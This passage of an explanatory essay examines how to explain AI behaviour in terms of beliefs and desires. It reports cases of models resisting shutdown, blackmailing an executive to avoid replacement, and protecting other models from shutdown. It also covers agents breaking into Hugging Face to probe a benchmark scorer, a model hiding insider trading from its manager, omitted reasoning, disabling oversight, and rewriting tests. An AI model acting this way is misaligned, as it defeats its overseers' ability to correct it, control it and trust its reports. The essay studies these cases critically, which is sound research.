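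One explanation is that o3 wanted to survive. Another is that it wanted to finish the problems and believed that a shutdown would prevent this, so survival mattered only as a means to finishing them. A third is that it wanted to do what the user asked but was unsure which of two conflicting instructions mattered more.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test and varied the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

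| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

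Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. When they gave o3 and o4-mini their clearest instructions, neither model tried to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs.

The last row is good evidence against a strong desire to survive, since a model with that desire would have just as much reason to resist after handing in its answers. The threat of being wiped should also have provoked some resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a weak desire to survive is still possible, because a stronger desire to follow instructions could have outweighed it every time.

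It is harder to tell whether the model was confused or keen to finish. The statement about priority would have informed a model that did not know what the user wanted, but it would also have given a stronger order to a model that knew and cared more about the maths. Gemini's written reasoning partly supports confusion. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A model that believed this could have a reason to get around the shutdown even if it only wanted to please the user.

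Later results make confusion less convincing as a complete explanation. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report a larger Palisade study, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Clearer and stronger instructions changed how often models resisted, and people on both sides of the dispute now think something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour.

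By Doyle's means clause, an agent with almost any desire has a reason to avoid a shutdown if it believes the shutdown would prevent what it wants. A user may be able to override a desire that comes from the prompt by adding another sentence to the prompt, but this may not work if the desire comes from training.

A desire to finish a task cannot explain every case of resistance. In an Anthropic experiment, also from 2025, models found out from company emails that they were about to be replaced and that they could blackmail the executive responsible. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have the same aims. In their reasoning, some appealed to self-preservation, while others expressed doubt that the new model would serve the company as well as they did. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

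Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing patterns in human writing, where people protect one another, or that they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity with other AIs. The first explanation is compatible with the other two, because a model could have learned either desire from human writing. To separate a general aversion to harm from solidarity, researchers could test whether models also protect a human worker who faces a similar loss, since solidarity with AIs would give them no reason to do so.

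### The motives in the Hugging Face incident

Investigators of real incidents often have to explain behaviour they cannot reproduce. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, The Decoder reported the first explanation, which was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

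This explanation depends on a false belief. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to obtain a piece of data called a flag. The agents had found another way to work out their flags, but they believed that the scorer would read a record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained as intended. OpenAI was not running this check, but expecting it gave the agents a reason to find out how to pass it. A desire for the flags alone would have given them little reason to steal the flags, since they could already work them out.

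The evidence for the motive is weaker than this account suggests. METR had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and tag every motive they found. The systems tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 agents received both tags. METR's conclusion therefore depends partly on a further judgement about which motive was primary. For about 60% of the agents, the primary motive was judged to be understanding the scorer, and for roughly 30% it was finding solutions or records.

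METR notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that agents may have wanted the records for reasons other than copying answers. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. So it would be wrong to say that the agents in general wanted to understand the scorer and had no interest in the answers.

METR did not have time to check the tags closely. The AI system that did the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The analysis also depended on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out what actually influenced them.

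METR also could not run the obvious experiment, because OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the agents. With access to the model, investigators could have given new agents the same tasks and told them that the scorer checked only the flag. Agents that cared about the scorer only because of the imagined check should then have submitted their flags and stopped, while agents that wanted the solutions for some other reason should have kept looking.

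### Why a lie requires a belief

Investigators who suspect a model of lying need to establish what it believes as well as its motives. Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that the pool is open when it is closed. The chatbot has lied if it believes that the pool is closed and wants the guest to think otherwise, but it has made a mistake if it believes that the pool is open. On the usual definition, to lie is to say something you believe to be false in order to get someone else to believe it. To deceive someone is to give them a false belief on purpose, with or without a lie. A system with no beliefs or intentions could mislead people but could not lie to them. Smolin and Wilder point out that evaluators who measure deception therefore presuppose that the model has beliefs.

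The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues released in 2025, makes this assumption explicit. They first ask a model about a fact in a neutral setting and take its answer as its belief. They then ask again in a setting that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a job promoting a company with something to hide. They count the second answer as a lie if it contradicts the belief, whether or not the belief was true. They score accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

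A model that answered at random would often contradict itself without lying, so MASK asks the neutral question in more than one way and checks whether the answers agree. The pressured setting must also give the model a motive to lie without giving it evidence about the question. If the instructions to the publicist state that the accusations against the company are false, a model that denies them may have changed its mind rather than lied.

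It is also difficult to show that a model intends anyone to believe what it writes. An actor who says "I am the king of Denmark" contradicts what he would say at home, but he isn't lying, because he doesn't intend the audience to believe him. *Lessons from a Chimp* by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describes an experiment in which a model managed an imaginary share portfolio, traded on an insider tip and sometimes hid this from its manager. In one case it reasoned, "I can't admit to acting on insider information". We would expect this both from a model that wanted to mislead the manager and from one continuing a story about a crooked trader. To distinguish the two, researchers could tell the model that the manager has already read the tip and seen the trade. A model that wanted to mislead would then have little reason to keep the tip secret, while one following the usual plot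 might still hide it.

Some researchers suspect deception when a model's reasoning omits something that affected its answer. In a study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, hints often changed models' answers, but this influence appeared in their reasoning only 20–30% of the time. Such an omission is deceptive only if the model believed that the hint had affected its answer. People are often wrong about what influenced their choices, and we don't consider that lying.

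### The case against mental words

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, is repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes. One of these apes, a chimpanzee called Washoe, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have been inventing a compound word, or naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumbled, repetitive request for an orange, 16 signs long. Terrace suggested that the apes had merely learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

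Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming likewise rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions, and rarely specify which more mundane explanation they are meant to rule out. They also object that many researchers use words such as "scheme" before they have enough evidence to justify them. In one set of experiments, researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Some models then disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that they could do so, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do without such instructions.

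Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like descriptions of language models were common and becoming more so. They accept that these descriptions are often useful. Their broader objection is that the assumptions behind them may stop researchers from considering other ways to build and understand models.

Words like "believe" and "want" can also mislead the public. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Someone who reads that a model "wanted" to avoid being shut down may easily conclude that it was afraid.

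Summerfield and colleagues are right that researchers need controls and rival explanations, but using them doesn't require giving up words like "believe" and "want". Terrace replaced a claim about Nim's grammar with a simpler one, that Nim wanted an orange and had learned what to do to get it, and this explained why the signs were so repetitive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also explained Gemini's behavior by its beliefs and desires. They doubted that it wanted to survive, and proposed instead that it was unsure what the user wanted.

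Describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is justified if it predicts the system's behavior in new cases better than the alternatives. Smolin and Wilder's experiments are the best example, and their poorer results with weaker models show that the standard is not trivial to meet.

Predictive success justifies using a mental word only if that word helps make the predictions. Summerfield and colleagues separate several claims that "scheming" combines, including that a model has goals people did not intend, that it pursues them without instruction, and that it knows they are unwanted and hides them. The coding agent that wants a clean report might fit the first two without knowing that the shop would object. Calling it a schemer would lead the shop to expect concealment that may never happen.

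Avoiding mental words also has risks. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against judging models too closely by human standards. One mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it performed poorly, when something incidental to the task interfered. Another is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people would solve it differently.

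### Where the explanations are likely to fail

Predictions from beliefs and desires are least reliable in new situations, especially when goals that used to go together separate. If every clean report in the coding agent's training came from working code, we cannot tell from its record whether it wants clean reports or working code. The Hugging Face incident involved such a separation. The benchmark paper estimates that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. An observer who had seen the agents only on solvable tasks might reasonably have concluded that they wanted to do the tasks as asked.

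Observers may also be wrong to look for one set of beliefs across all situations. Friedman and Duede mention the view that people's beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. If a model's beliefs are also fragmented, a belief inferred while it is planning may not predict what it does while writing code.

Changes in wording cause failures too. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a model that fails when a question changes slightly to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. We would begin to suspect that the student had memorised the answers. But they add that a failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability intact. Language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example, partly because they receive tokens rather than separate letters.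 People make odd mistakes as well. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah's.

The shutdown experiments show how hard it can be to judge such cases. Palisade also told models that allowing the shutdown took priority, but its wording worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's. If the two wordings meant the same thing, models should have formed much the same beliefs about what the user wanted. However, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version also explained that the model should go on and ask for the next problem, which they had added because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the difference may therefore have come from better information about how to comply. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was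 in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. This is harder to explain, because developers generally train models to give those instructions priority, so a model that wanted to obey the higher authority should have been more likely to obey the instruction there.

Another problem is that two prompts may bring out different personas without the experimenter noticing. In MASK, the model may answer the neutral question as the usual assistant and the pressured one as a loyal publicist. If each persona has its own beliefs, a contradiction between their answers is not necessarily a lie. The shop's coding agent might likewise repair the program when told it is a senior engineer, but rewrite the test when told it is a contestant in a speed-programming competition. Someone who had watched it only as an engineer would then be wrong about what it would do as a contestant.
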